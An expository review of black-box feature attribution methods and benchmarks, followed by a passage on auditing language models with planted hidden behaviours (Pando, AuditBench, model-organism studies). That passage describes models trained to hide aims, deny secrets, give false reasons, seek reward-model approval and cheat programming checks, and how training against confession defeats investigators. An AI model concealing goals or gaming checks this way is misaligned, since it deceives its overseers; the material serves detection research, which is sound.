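Let $f(z)$ be the target model's output for a copy $z$, and let $z'$ be a list of 1s and 0s showing which parts the copy keeps. LIME looks for the scores $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-w\cdot z'\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the original and the copy, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights shrink with distance.

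These tests can reveal a problem that does not show up in accuracy figures. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on posts outside its training data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

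Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases that LIME cannot explain. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no particular patch accounts for the label, because the colour covers the whole image. If the target model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no weighted sum that fits it well.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found weights that make the fitted scores equal to Shapley values. For an input with $M$ features, KernelSHAP tests copies that keep the original values of some set of features $S$. It fills in the other features with values from other records in the data and averages the outputs. The weight of each set is

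$$\pi(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

With ten features, a set of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, while a set of five has a weight of about 0.0014, 70 times less. KernelSHAP therefore gives the most weight to copies that keep almost nothing or almost everything, whereas LIME gives little weight to copies that have lost most of their parts. The formula gives infinite weight to the full set and the empty set, which forces the sum to match the target model exactly for both.

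If KernelSHAP tests every set, the scores are exactly the Shapley values, even when the target model is far from a weighted sum. Ten features have 1,024 sets, but 30 have more than a billion, so in practice KernelSHAP tests a sample. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) relates the method to the design of experiments, since each score is a weighted contrast between the outputs of different tests. The weights also affect the conclusions. According to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), LIME's usual weights and the Shapley weights divide non-linear effects among the features quite differently.

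### Methods that use gradients

A program can calculate the gradient for every feature at once by working backwards through the network's layers, which requires access to the weights. Integrated gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT, also need this access, but they are usually much faster than LIME, which took about ten minutes to explain each prediction of Google's Inception image classifier in 2016.

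Without access to the model's internals, a program has to estimate gradients one feature at a time, as the black-box version of DETECT did. A gradient also describes only tiny changes, so it can mislead about larger ones. If a lender approves everyone who earns at least $35,000, the gradient for an applicant on $32,000 is zero, because a few extra dollars make no difference.

### What the scores leave out

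Scores are brief and easy to compare. KernelSHAP can reduce 1,024 test results to ten numbers, all in the same units as the target model's output. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) points out that a weighted sum can usefully summarise each feature's average contribution even when the contributions aren't additive.

But averages hide interactions, which is why lenders A and B had the same scores. They also hide thresholds: a score for Mr Jones's income would not reveal that the cut-off is $35,000. They can even hide the direction of an effect. Suppose two models rate applicants from 0 to 1 by income alone, and the bank's data contain one applicant at each of five incomes:

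| Income | $10,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 | $90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Falling model | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With only one feature, the Shapley value is the applicant's rating minus the average rating. For the applicant on $50,000, this is 0.50 − 0.40 = +0.10 under both models. Yet a rise to $70,000 would help this applicant under the first model and seriously harm them under the second, a difference that one counterfactual edit shows. KernelSHAP ran the target model at $70,000 to calculate the average, but the Shapley value does not preserve that result.

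### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this result for attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for efficiency, with the model's output averaged over the baseline's inputs if there are several. A method is linear if, whenever the target model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, have both properties.

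The theorem also makes two assumptions about the setting:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that interests the user.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way within that range and follow straight-line segments outside it. Reasonably large neural networks satisfy this.

The proof starts with any behaviour near the input, such as a rating that rises with income, and any score for the feature. One can then shift the baseline average until the feature receives that score, changing only the model's outputs further from the input. A model whose rating rises with income and a model whose rating falls with it can therefore give income the same score.

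Now suppose a user has some rule for deciding from the scores whether more income would help. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models where income helps, that the rule detects this. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all models where income does not help, that the rule correctly rejects the idea. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

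which is no better than ignoring the scores and guessing at random.

This guarantee covers only the worst case, so it does not show how often scores mislead users about ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues also considered a family of simple curves, $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. Under their conditions, the sign of a complete and linear score does not match the direction of the curve between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

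They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and tested the scores on two tasks, deciding whether to raise or lower a feature and detecting whether the output is sensitive to it at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image experiments scored individual pixels, which is a harsh test, since people usually look at whole regions of a heat map.

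The theorem limits what users can infer from SHAP's scores. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* misreads it as showing that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties all at once, but SHAP has all of them. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove are reliable for small enough changes.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features together as a partial solution.

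Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing for it directly. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by $\varepsilon$, and the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the feature. With $n$ random tests in that range, the chance of detecting such an effect is at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

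with no false alarms. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$, five tests give a 92 per cent chance. The number needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten, it is roughly 20,000 tests for a 90 per cent chance.

### Reporting the flipped cases

Another remedy is to report some of the tests along with the summary. White and Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, do this with CLEAR, their method for combining flipped cases with a fitted equation:

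1. CLEAR changes one feature at a time in regular steps until the target model's classification flips.
2. It runs the target model on 50,000 invented inputs and selects about 200 between the original and the nearest flips, with the classes roughly balanced.
3. It fits an equation to these inputs. The equation can include squared terms and interactions, and must give the correct output for the original input.
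4. It compares the equation's predictions about the flipped cases with what the target model actually did, and reports the error.

In White and Garcez's later example, a network gave one person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. When CLEAR changed the person's marital status to married, the probability rose to 0.57. The equation predicted 0.61, so CLEAR reported an error of 0.04.

Another example was less successful. A network gave a patient a 0.72 probability of diabetes, and the classification flipped when the patient's glucose reading fell to −1.08 on a standardised scale. The equation predicted that it would flip at −0.72. Because CLEAR reports both numbers, a reader can see that the equation is unreliable for glucose.

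LIME did not report errors of this kind. White and Garcez extracted the fitted values from its online tutorial and found that these values differed from the target model's probabilities by more than 0.4 in about 20 per cent of the explanations.

White and Garcez found that, by their own measure, CLEAR's equations were on average over 40 per cent more faithful than LIME's across five data sets. That measure favours CLEAR, which can also include the flipped cases in the data it fits. When it does, its reported error partly reflects how well the equation fits cases it has already used, so testing it on new counterfactual edits would be stricter.

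### Attribution as hypothesis testing

Unimportant features rarely score exactly zero, so users need a way to decide which scores to take seriously. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) treats this as a statistical problem. It counts a feature as important if the target model's output is surprising compared with its outputs when plausible but uninformative values replace that feature.

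The Interpretability Randomization Test replaces a feature $K$ times. If $c$ replacements give an output at least as high as the original, the *p*-value is $(1+c)/(K+1)$. With $K=100$ and $c=4$, this is 5/101, or about 0.05. A standard correction makes the threshold stricter to allow for the number of features tested.

Generating that many realistic images or sentences is slow, so their One-Shot Feature Test replaces each feature only once. If a feature is unimportant, its replacement is as likely to raise the output as to lower it. The number of large rises therefore indicates how many of the large falls are due to chance. If the output falls by at least 2 for 20 features and rises by at least 2 for three, the estimated proportion of false discoveries among the 20 is (1 + 3)/20, or 20 per cent. The test chooses its cut-off to keep this estimate below a limit set by the user.

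In simulations that limited the rate of false discoveries to 20 per cent, the actual rate was usually well below the limit and never above 21.2 per cent. The tests found between 60 and 98 per cent of the important features in a neural network, but almost none in a model with sharp thresholds and correlated inputs. The mathematical guarantees depend on the features or test results being independent, or dependent only in certain ways.

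Users can inspect the replacements. In a photograph of two impalas, LIME selected the left one as important and the One-Shot Feature Test selected the right one. Replacing the right impala with background greatly reduced the classifier's probability for "impala", while replacing the left one hardly changed it.

Inspection can also reveal mistakes. In a photograph of an airship, the test selected a patch of empty sky as important. The program that filled in the patch had produced unrealistic sky, and the probability of "airship" fell from 0.97 to 0.81. The classifier may have been reacting to the strange patch rather than the loss of the original sky.

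### Inputs unlike real data

KernelSHAP has the same problem because it usually fills in missing features as if they were independent. To explain a decision about a 20-year-old, it may combine that age with another customer's 30 years of employment. No such person appears in the training data or will ever apply for a loan, but the target model's output for them still affects the score.

One solution is to fill in values that are likely given the unchanged features. The software package *shapr* (2025) calculates Shapley values this way. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, these match the usual Shapley values only if the features are independent. The drawback is that features the target model ignores can receive scores, as Sundararajan and Najmi found in their diabetes model.

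Li and Ting (2025) argue in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* that a valid attribution must come from an unmodified data set, which rules out LIME and the usual versions of SHAP. Their method, DFAX, creates no new inputs. If the target model refuses an applicant aged 20, DFAX scores age by estimating how common that age is among refused applicants and subtracting how common it is among approved ones. Li and Ting report that DFAX was more effective and efficient than competing methods on ten data sets.

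Li and Ting accept that LIME and SHAP serve a different purpose, which is to describe the target model's behaviour across all possible inputs. They consider this less useful in practice, but it matters to anyone who expects the inputs to change or worries that someone will choose them maliciously.

DFAX also lacks the main advantage of a test, which is that the tester changes one thing and holds the rest constant. If refused applicants tend to be young, youth can receive a high score even if the model uses only income. Or suppose a model approves only people who have exactly one of two independent strengths, and half of all applicants have each strength. Each strength is then equally common among approved and refused applicants, so DFAX would score both at zero, although together they determine every decision.

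### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can measure an attribution method's errors directly if they build the target model themselves. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, constructed small networks by hand, each with one kind of behaviour. They defined the right scores by resetting features to a baseline, then measured each method's mean squared error:

| Method | Weighted sum | One feature cancels another | One feature changes another's weight | AND | OR |
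|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (plain linear fit) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

All four methods are accurate when the target model is a weighted sum. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results of LIME and KernelSHAP on other models to their linear fits. The linear fit cannot fully explain KernelSHAP's results, because it gives exact Shapley values when KernelSHAP tests every set of features. Shapley sampling, which estimates the same values by averaging over random feature orders, did much better, so most of KernelSHAP's extra error probably came from how it estimated the values, for example from testing too few sets.

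When two features interact, the benchmark's right answers also depend on the order in which it resets them. The benchmark uses a fixed order, whereas the Shapley value averages over both orders. Some of the error for Shapley sampling therefore comes from this difference in definition.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to reply with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They measured roughly what share of the attribution each method gave to that word. Removing each word in turn and comparing the outputs scored a perfect 1.000. Shapley sampling scored 0.669, LIME 0.367, KernelSHAP 0.135 and integrated gradients 0.040.

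The simplest form of testing therefore did best, but the task suited it because a single word controlled the response. If either of two words had been enough, removing one word at a time would have found neither, as at lender B. The target model was also unusual, because training had cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 50 per cent to 8 per cent. With a more gently trained version, no method scored above 0.08.

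*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) uses random logical formulas with three to ten variables. It defines each variable's correct score as its responsibility, $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that must change before changing this one flips the output. At lender B, for example, an applicant with both strengths must lose one before losing the other changes the decision, so each strength has a responsibility of ½. At lender A, each has a responsibility of 1 because losing either one changes the decision.

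The researchers measured how far each method's scores diverged from these answers, with 0 as a perfect match. These are the results for ten variables:

| Method | AND and OR only | NOT and exclusive OR also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |

Exclusive OR is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, so changing one variable can change the output in either direction, depending on the other. A single average contribution describes this badly. B-ReX, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues' own black-box tool, searches for combinations of changes that flip the output and uses them to estimate responsibility, the quantity the benchmark scores. Its lead is therefore unsurprising, but it shows that black-box tests can recover this information.

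In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) addressed unrealistic replacements by building artificial images, tables and time series out of separate parts, so that removing a part, such as a bird's wings, does not leave a strange patch behind. The right score for a part is the change in the target model's output when that part is removed. They compared the scores from nine widely used methods with these right scores and found significant limitations in the methods.

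All three benchmarks define the right answer by what happens when someone changes the input. They can identify an attribution method that summarises these changes badly, but they cannot show that the changes reveal how a model works internally. Removing one part of the input at a time also gives two parts a score of zero when either one alone is enough to produce the model's output.

### Which faults other generated tests share

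Any program that edits inputs can produce unrealistic ones. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues blacked out segments of photographs, a label might have changed because of the black shapes instead of the missing content. Better generators reduce this problem, and Burns and colleagues suggest using a second model to filter out implausible replacements. But a filter that is too strict could remove unusual inputs that a tester may need to separate two features that normally occur together.

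Generated tests also depend on what someone chooses to vary. LIME varies patches of an image, so it cannot describe the effect of a sepia tint, just as Alhazen could not describe a bug that its features did not express.

Individual test results avoid the faults of averaging. They show the direction of a change, and a tester with enough of them can locate a threshold or identify an interaction. A tester who notices an absurd input can discard that result, whereas in a Shapley value it is already averaged with the others. But few people can make sense of 1,024 separate results, and reducing them to one number per feature would hide the interactions again. A short rule or an equation with interaction terms can preserve the interactions, provided the tester checks it on new inputs.

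## Experiments on models with planted rules and hidden behaviours

Experiments with planted behaviour can measure how often investigators infer the right rule from test results, and how much a tool for inspecting the model's internals helps them.

An early audit of this kind made internal tools look promising. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, which are programs that predict human ratings and guide a model's training. They also trained it to conceal this aim. Teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing what it was hiding. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden aim. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) attributes their success to inspecting sparse autoencoder features. But the teams could use several techniques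 and investigated only one model, so the audit cannot show how much the autoencoder helped beyond what they might have learned from questioning the model alone.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to deny knowing a secret, then compared how well internal tools and prompting techniques helped an investigating model guess it. Both helped, but prompting techniques helped more.

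A tool that inspects a model's internals may appear to succeed when an investigator could have learned the model's rule just as well by asking it better questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder. Their benchmark, *Pando*, therefore controls what each model reveals about itself.

### Pando

Each Pando model gives a yes-or-no answer about a case described by ten fields. The three settings are buying a car, choosing a film and deciding whether to break a safety policy. In the car setting, the fields include price, year and type of interior. For each model, Zhong and colleagues generated a random decision tree that used between one and four of the fields, then trained Gemma 2, a small open language model, to follow it. They made 720 models, replacing any that answered correctly in 95 per cent or less of new cases.

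A third of the models learned to add a truthful reason to each answer, a third learned to add a false one, and a third learned to give only the answer. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a model that breaks the safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The truthful reason for this decision lists those three facts, while the false reason lists the user's lack of authorisation, the complexity of the request and the user's low trust score, none of which affects the decision.

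Every investigator received the target model's answers to the same ten randomly drawn cases. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule to fit those answers, and a second language model applied the rule to 90 new cases. Most investigators also received one extra source of information about the ten cases, such as the target model's stated reasons or the output of an internal tool.

Two of the internal tools, plain gradients and a refinement of them called relevance patching, are forms of feature attribution. The others are forms of internal analysis. The logit lens translates activations from partway through the network into the words they most strongly predict. A sparse autoencoder lists active features with short descriptions, and circuit tracing graphs how such features affect one another and the answer.

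These are the average percentages of new cases that the investigators predicted correctly:

| Added to the ten answers | No reasons given | Truthful reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
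| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about two points. The models' stated reasons were more useful than any internal tool when they were truthful, but false ones made predictions slightly worse than having no extra information. Relevance patching gave an uplift of about four to six points in all three conditions. The logit lens, the autoencoder and circuit tracing gave no reliable uplift in any of them.

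Accuracy depended heavily on how many fields a model used, which the averages do not show. An investigator given only the ten answers, without reasons, correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of new cases for models that used one field, but 57.2 per cent for models that used four. Relevance patching helped most with rules of two or three fields. It also helped more when investigators saw fewer answers, with a lead of about ten points when they saw only three.

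Single runs are much less reliable than these averages. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) ran the investigator with relevance patching five times on each of two Pando car models. The investigator found the right rule every time for the model that used only the year. The other model used fuel economy, interior and horsepower, and none of the five runs found its full rule. One run proposed a rule about fuel economy alone, and three proposed rules based mainly on interior and price, although price was irrelevant. The accuracy of the five rules ranged from 47 to 87 per cent.

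### How much an internal tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on the uplift from an internal tool. Let $D$ be the ten cases and answers, $V$ the model's stated reasons, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's answer to it. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has $D$, $V$ and $X$, and $A_1$ the accuracy of the best one that also has $W$. Then

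$$0\le A_1-A_0\le\sqrt{I/2}.$$

Here $I$ is the conditional mutual information between $W$ and $Y$. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has $D$, $V$ and $X$.

The lower limit is zero because an ideal predictor can ignore a useless tool. The best predictor always chooses the more probable answer, so its accuracy depends on how far the probability of "yes" is from one half. The tool can therefore raise accuracy by no more than the average amount it shifts that probability. Pinsker's inequality limits this average shift in proportion to the square root of the information the tool provides, which gives the upper limit.

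If a model's stated reasons reveal its whole rule, the answer to every new case is already known, so $I$ is zero and no internal tool can help. A tool that provides 0.02 natural units of information can add at most ten percentage points.

GPT-5.1 was not the ideal investigator that the limit assumes. Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program that generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that disagreed with any of the ten answers, and predicted each new case by a vote among the rest. Without using any internal tool, it correctly predicted 77.1 per cent of cases when the models gave no reasons, compared with 75.0 per cent for GPT-5.1. When the models gave false reasons, it scored 78.5 per cent, almost the same as relevance patching.

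The program had an advantage because it could assume that every rule was a decision tree. Its score shows that the ten answers contained information that GPT-5.1 did not use. Part of the 4.7-point uplift from relevance patching may therefore have come from directing GPT-5.1 to patterns already in the answers, rather than from new information from inside the model.

### Finding the fields and finding the rule

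Relevance patching helped more with identifying the right fields than with predicting answers. Zhong and colleagues used F1 to compare the fields named in each proposed rule with those the target model used. F1 combines the share of named fields that are right with the share of right fields that are named. If a model uses three fields and an investigator names three, two of them correct, F1 is 67 per cent. With no reasons given, investigators' F1 averaged 78.4 per cent with relevance patching and 61.6 per cent without it.

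For models that used four fields, the gap in F1 was even wider, at 56.7 against 34.0 per cent, but accuracy rose only from 57.2 to 60.8 per cent. Knowing the fields is not enough because a tree that uses four of them has 16 endpoints, each with its own answer, and ten cases cannot reach them all. The investigator also has to work out the thresholds that separate the endpoints. Attribution can show that price matters without showing that the model's answer changes at $40,000, and Mr Jones's income score had the same limitation.

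To see why the other internal tools did not help, Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores that each tool gave to the five two-valued fields in 80 car models. They measured how much of the variation in scores depended on which field it was, on the field's value, and on whether the planted rule used it:

| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
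| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder, most distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

For example, descriptions of the autoencoder's most distinctive features mentioned a car's condition an average of 110 times for models that ignored it and 123 times for models that used it. These features respond to any mention of the car's condition, and the text always mentions it. Relevance patching gave condition an average score of 2.5 when the model ignored it and 9.0 when the model used it.

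The autoencoders came from the original Gemma 2, so they may have failed because they had no feature for a rule added later. Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the training, partly to keep the activations closer to those the autoencoders were built for, but the tools that had failed still gave no clear benefit. They also had a programming agent spend about 25 hours developing 78 versions of the investigator. The best version improved on relevance patching by only one or two points, and the agent found no fundamentally new source of information.

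### Random tests and chosen tests

The investigators in Pando could not choose their ten cases, so 75.0 per cent is the accuracy of inference from random tests. A tester who can choose cases often needs far fewer tests, as in the earlier example of an AND rule with ten facts. Zhong and colleagues describe letting investigators choose their cases as a natural next step.

To determine which fields each model used, Pando built an answer key by changing one field 10,000 times while holding the others fixed, and counted the field as relevant if the answer changed more than 1 per cent of the time. These are counterfactual edits, so enough black-box tests can find the same fields that relevance patching helped to identify. In Pando, relevance patching has the advantage of providing information about all ten fields from each case, while an answer alone provides one yes or no.

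Ten chosen cases would still be too few to identify the most complex rules. Even if the investigator already knows the fields and thresholds, there are more than 30,000 roughly balanced ways to assign answers to 16 endpoints, and ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities. A fair comparison would let the investigator choose cases and then measure how many are needed to match one use of relevance patching.

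### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues let their investigator choose its own tests. Their benchmark, AuditBench, consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger language model than Pando's. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in certain situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

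Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The first used only conversations with the confessions edited out. The second, a stricter method called KTO, also included the original confessions as examples to avoid. Combining these methods gave four versions of each of the 14 behaviours.

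The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in 2025. It could talk to the target model, and in most settings it had one additional tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each combination of target model and tool, or 896 per tool.

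The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. Three prompting tools hardly changed this rate when the investigator had to write every prompt itself. The success rates for the three tools rose to 51.6, 53.2 and 58.0 per cent when a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

This is strong evidence for the value of generated tests, although much of the gain depended on how the target models had been trained. The most successful tool found the behaviour in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents. Its prompts resembled the format of those documents, so it may have recovered descriptions of the behaviour from the training material as well as the behaviour itself. The gains were smaller on models trained on conversations. They largely disappeared when Sheshadri and colleagues had also used the stricter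 training against confession, and no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

The results for internal tools also depended on the training. These are the changes in success rate compared with ordinary chat, averaged over five internal tools:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Change with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Edited conversations | +6.7 points |
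| Conversations | Edited conversations | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

The averages combine tools of very different quality. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, improved on ordinary chat for eight of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit for any kind of target model. One tool, intended to make the target model more honest by changing its activations, reduced the overall success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent.

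Internal tools can still make a large difference in a particular case. In a model trained on documents to be sceptical of proposed AI regulations, the investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 runs using ordinary chat. A sparse autoencoder increased this to eight runs, because features about government and regulation led the investigator to ask about AI policy. The investigator succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two of the tools that used a helper model.

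None of the internal tools helped the investigator find the bias towards Anthropic researchers. With one of the helper-model tools, the investigator found it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The generated text often included people who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator compared how the target model treated staff from different companies. After finding a likely trigger, the investigator could check it with a simple counterfactual edit.

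### Good evidence that investigators do not use

Sheshadri and colleagues found useful evidence in the output of some tools when they examined it separately, but those tools did not help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause was that, in two thirds of the runs that offered one of the prompting tools, the investigator never used it. The investigator with the plain version of this tool succeeded in only about 15 per cent of runs on behaviours that the helper-model version reliably revealed.

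Tools could also distract the investigator. One setting provided summaries of earlier conversations between an automated tester and the target model. With these summaries, the investigator discovered that a model deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using ordinary chat. But it found an unusual concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. It asked the target model about a third as many questions as before, and many of those followed up suspicions raised by the summaries. The tool meant to increase honesty caused a similar problem, because it often made target models report faults they did not have.

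Even when the investigator saw relevant evidence, it could fail to form the right hypothesis. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the checking program expected. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the format of programming contests, a closely related subject, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not test whether the model would cheat.

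A tool's standalone score can therefore be a poor guide to its uplift. The gap also depends on the investigator, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect it may narrow as agents improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models now available, so a current investigator might choose better prompts without a helper and make better use of internal evidence. Both approaches could then succeed more often, but we can't tell from this experiment which would improve more.

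### Traces left by the training

The training that plants a behaviour can also leave traces unrelated to how the model carries it out. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with planted behaviours. They ran each model and its original version on the same random web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. When they translated this difference into words, it often revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference translated into words about cooking, although the web text had nothing to do with food.

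An investigator with these readouts identified the broad aim of the training for 91 per cent of the models. The best investigator with only chat did so for 39 per cent, even though it was allowed ten times as many questions. Details were harder to identify. Investigators scored highly on them for 30 per cent of the models with the readouts and 1 per cent with only chat.

Minder and colleagues suspect the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring baking. When they removed the trace, three models became worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, though some models then learned the planted facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little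 or no trace.

The 91 per cent success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on an ordinary chatbot. The method also requires the original model for comparison, which an outside investigator may not have.

Szablewski and colleagues tested the effect of training more systematically. They planted three harmless habits in small language models: believing false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in discussions of military subjects. They used seven training methods for each habit and adjusted the amount of training so that, with a few exceptions, the models showed the habit about equally often. A tester who counted references to submarines would therefore find little difference between most of the models trained to mention them.

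Internal tools did find large differences. With the activation oracle, investigators identified the habit in an average of 41.1 per cent of cases for the directly trained models, but only 16.3 per cent for models that learned the same habits by imitating those models' answers. The habits were also hard to identify when Szablewski and colleagues built them into normal chatbot training, which is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise in practice.

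Which training method was easiest or hardest to investigate depended on the habit, the original model and the internal tool. Mixing in unrelated text did not reliably help to hide a habit. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, success fell clearly in two, rose clearly in two and stayed about the same in four. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the variation between methods.

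As with lenders A and C, similar behaviour did not guarantee similar internals. But Szablewski and colleagues deliberately applied the internal tools in contexts unrelated to the habits. Their results show how well the tools can find a habit without triggering it. They do not measure how much the tools add to what a tester could find by asking about food or the armed forces.

### What carries over to ordinary models

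The main advantage of planting a behaviour is that researchers can see when an investigator fails. If an investigator explains a Pando model's decisions by price, and the planted tree does not use price, the explanation is wrong however plausible it sounds.

It is less clear what results on planted behaviours imply about ordinary ones. Zhong and colleagues argue that their negative results are a warning because their rules are short and use clearly labelled fields. If the logit lens cannot find a rule about car prices, it seems unlikely to find a complicated motive in a large chatbot. The traces that Minder and colleagues found support this argument, because these traces make planted behaviour easier to detect than behaviour learned from varied data.

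But planting a rule can also damage a model in ways that make some tools work worse. Wang and colleagues found that the Pando car models that gave no reasons had lost about 14 per cent of the original model's score for chat quality, and that their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. They retrained 80 models to follow the same rules by a gentler method, which largely restored both. When they reran nine of Pando's investigators, the one with the logit lens tended to improve most on the models that had recovered the most general knowledge and chat quality. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some of the logit lens's poor performance in Pando came from the way Zhong and colleagues planted the rules.

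A planted model may also acquire behaviour that nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their models trained with KTO continued past the end of an answer and invented the user's next message. They traced this to an error in the training data, corrected it, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An investigator who reported the invented messages would have described the model accurately but received no credit, because the answer key listed only the planted behaviour. The original Llama model may also have had behaviours that the key did not list.

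AuditBench's success rates also do not measure false alarms, because every target model has a hidden behaviour and the investigator knows that it is looking for one. With an ordinary model, it would first have to decide whether there was anything to find. An investigator that made ten guesses about an ordinary chatbot could easily report several problems that do not exist. One of the internal tools produced false confessions, which suggests that some tools would make this worse.

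An ordinary behaviour may not have a rule as simple as a planted one. Zhong and colleagues designed each Pando tree to use at most four fields. A bank's model might combine hundreds of weak influences, and any short description would then be wrong for many applicants. Experiments with planted rules can measure how well investigators find a short rule that exists, but not how often ordinary models have one.

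Wang and colleagues tried to make their own planted models more realistic by training Llama 3.1 8B to show biases that a medical model might plausibly learn. One version favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another favoured aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third favoured low doses for Asian patients. They trained only the models' final answers, not their written reasoning. They also used counterfactual examples without the relevant trait so that the models would learn to depend on that trait.

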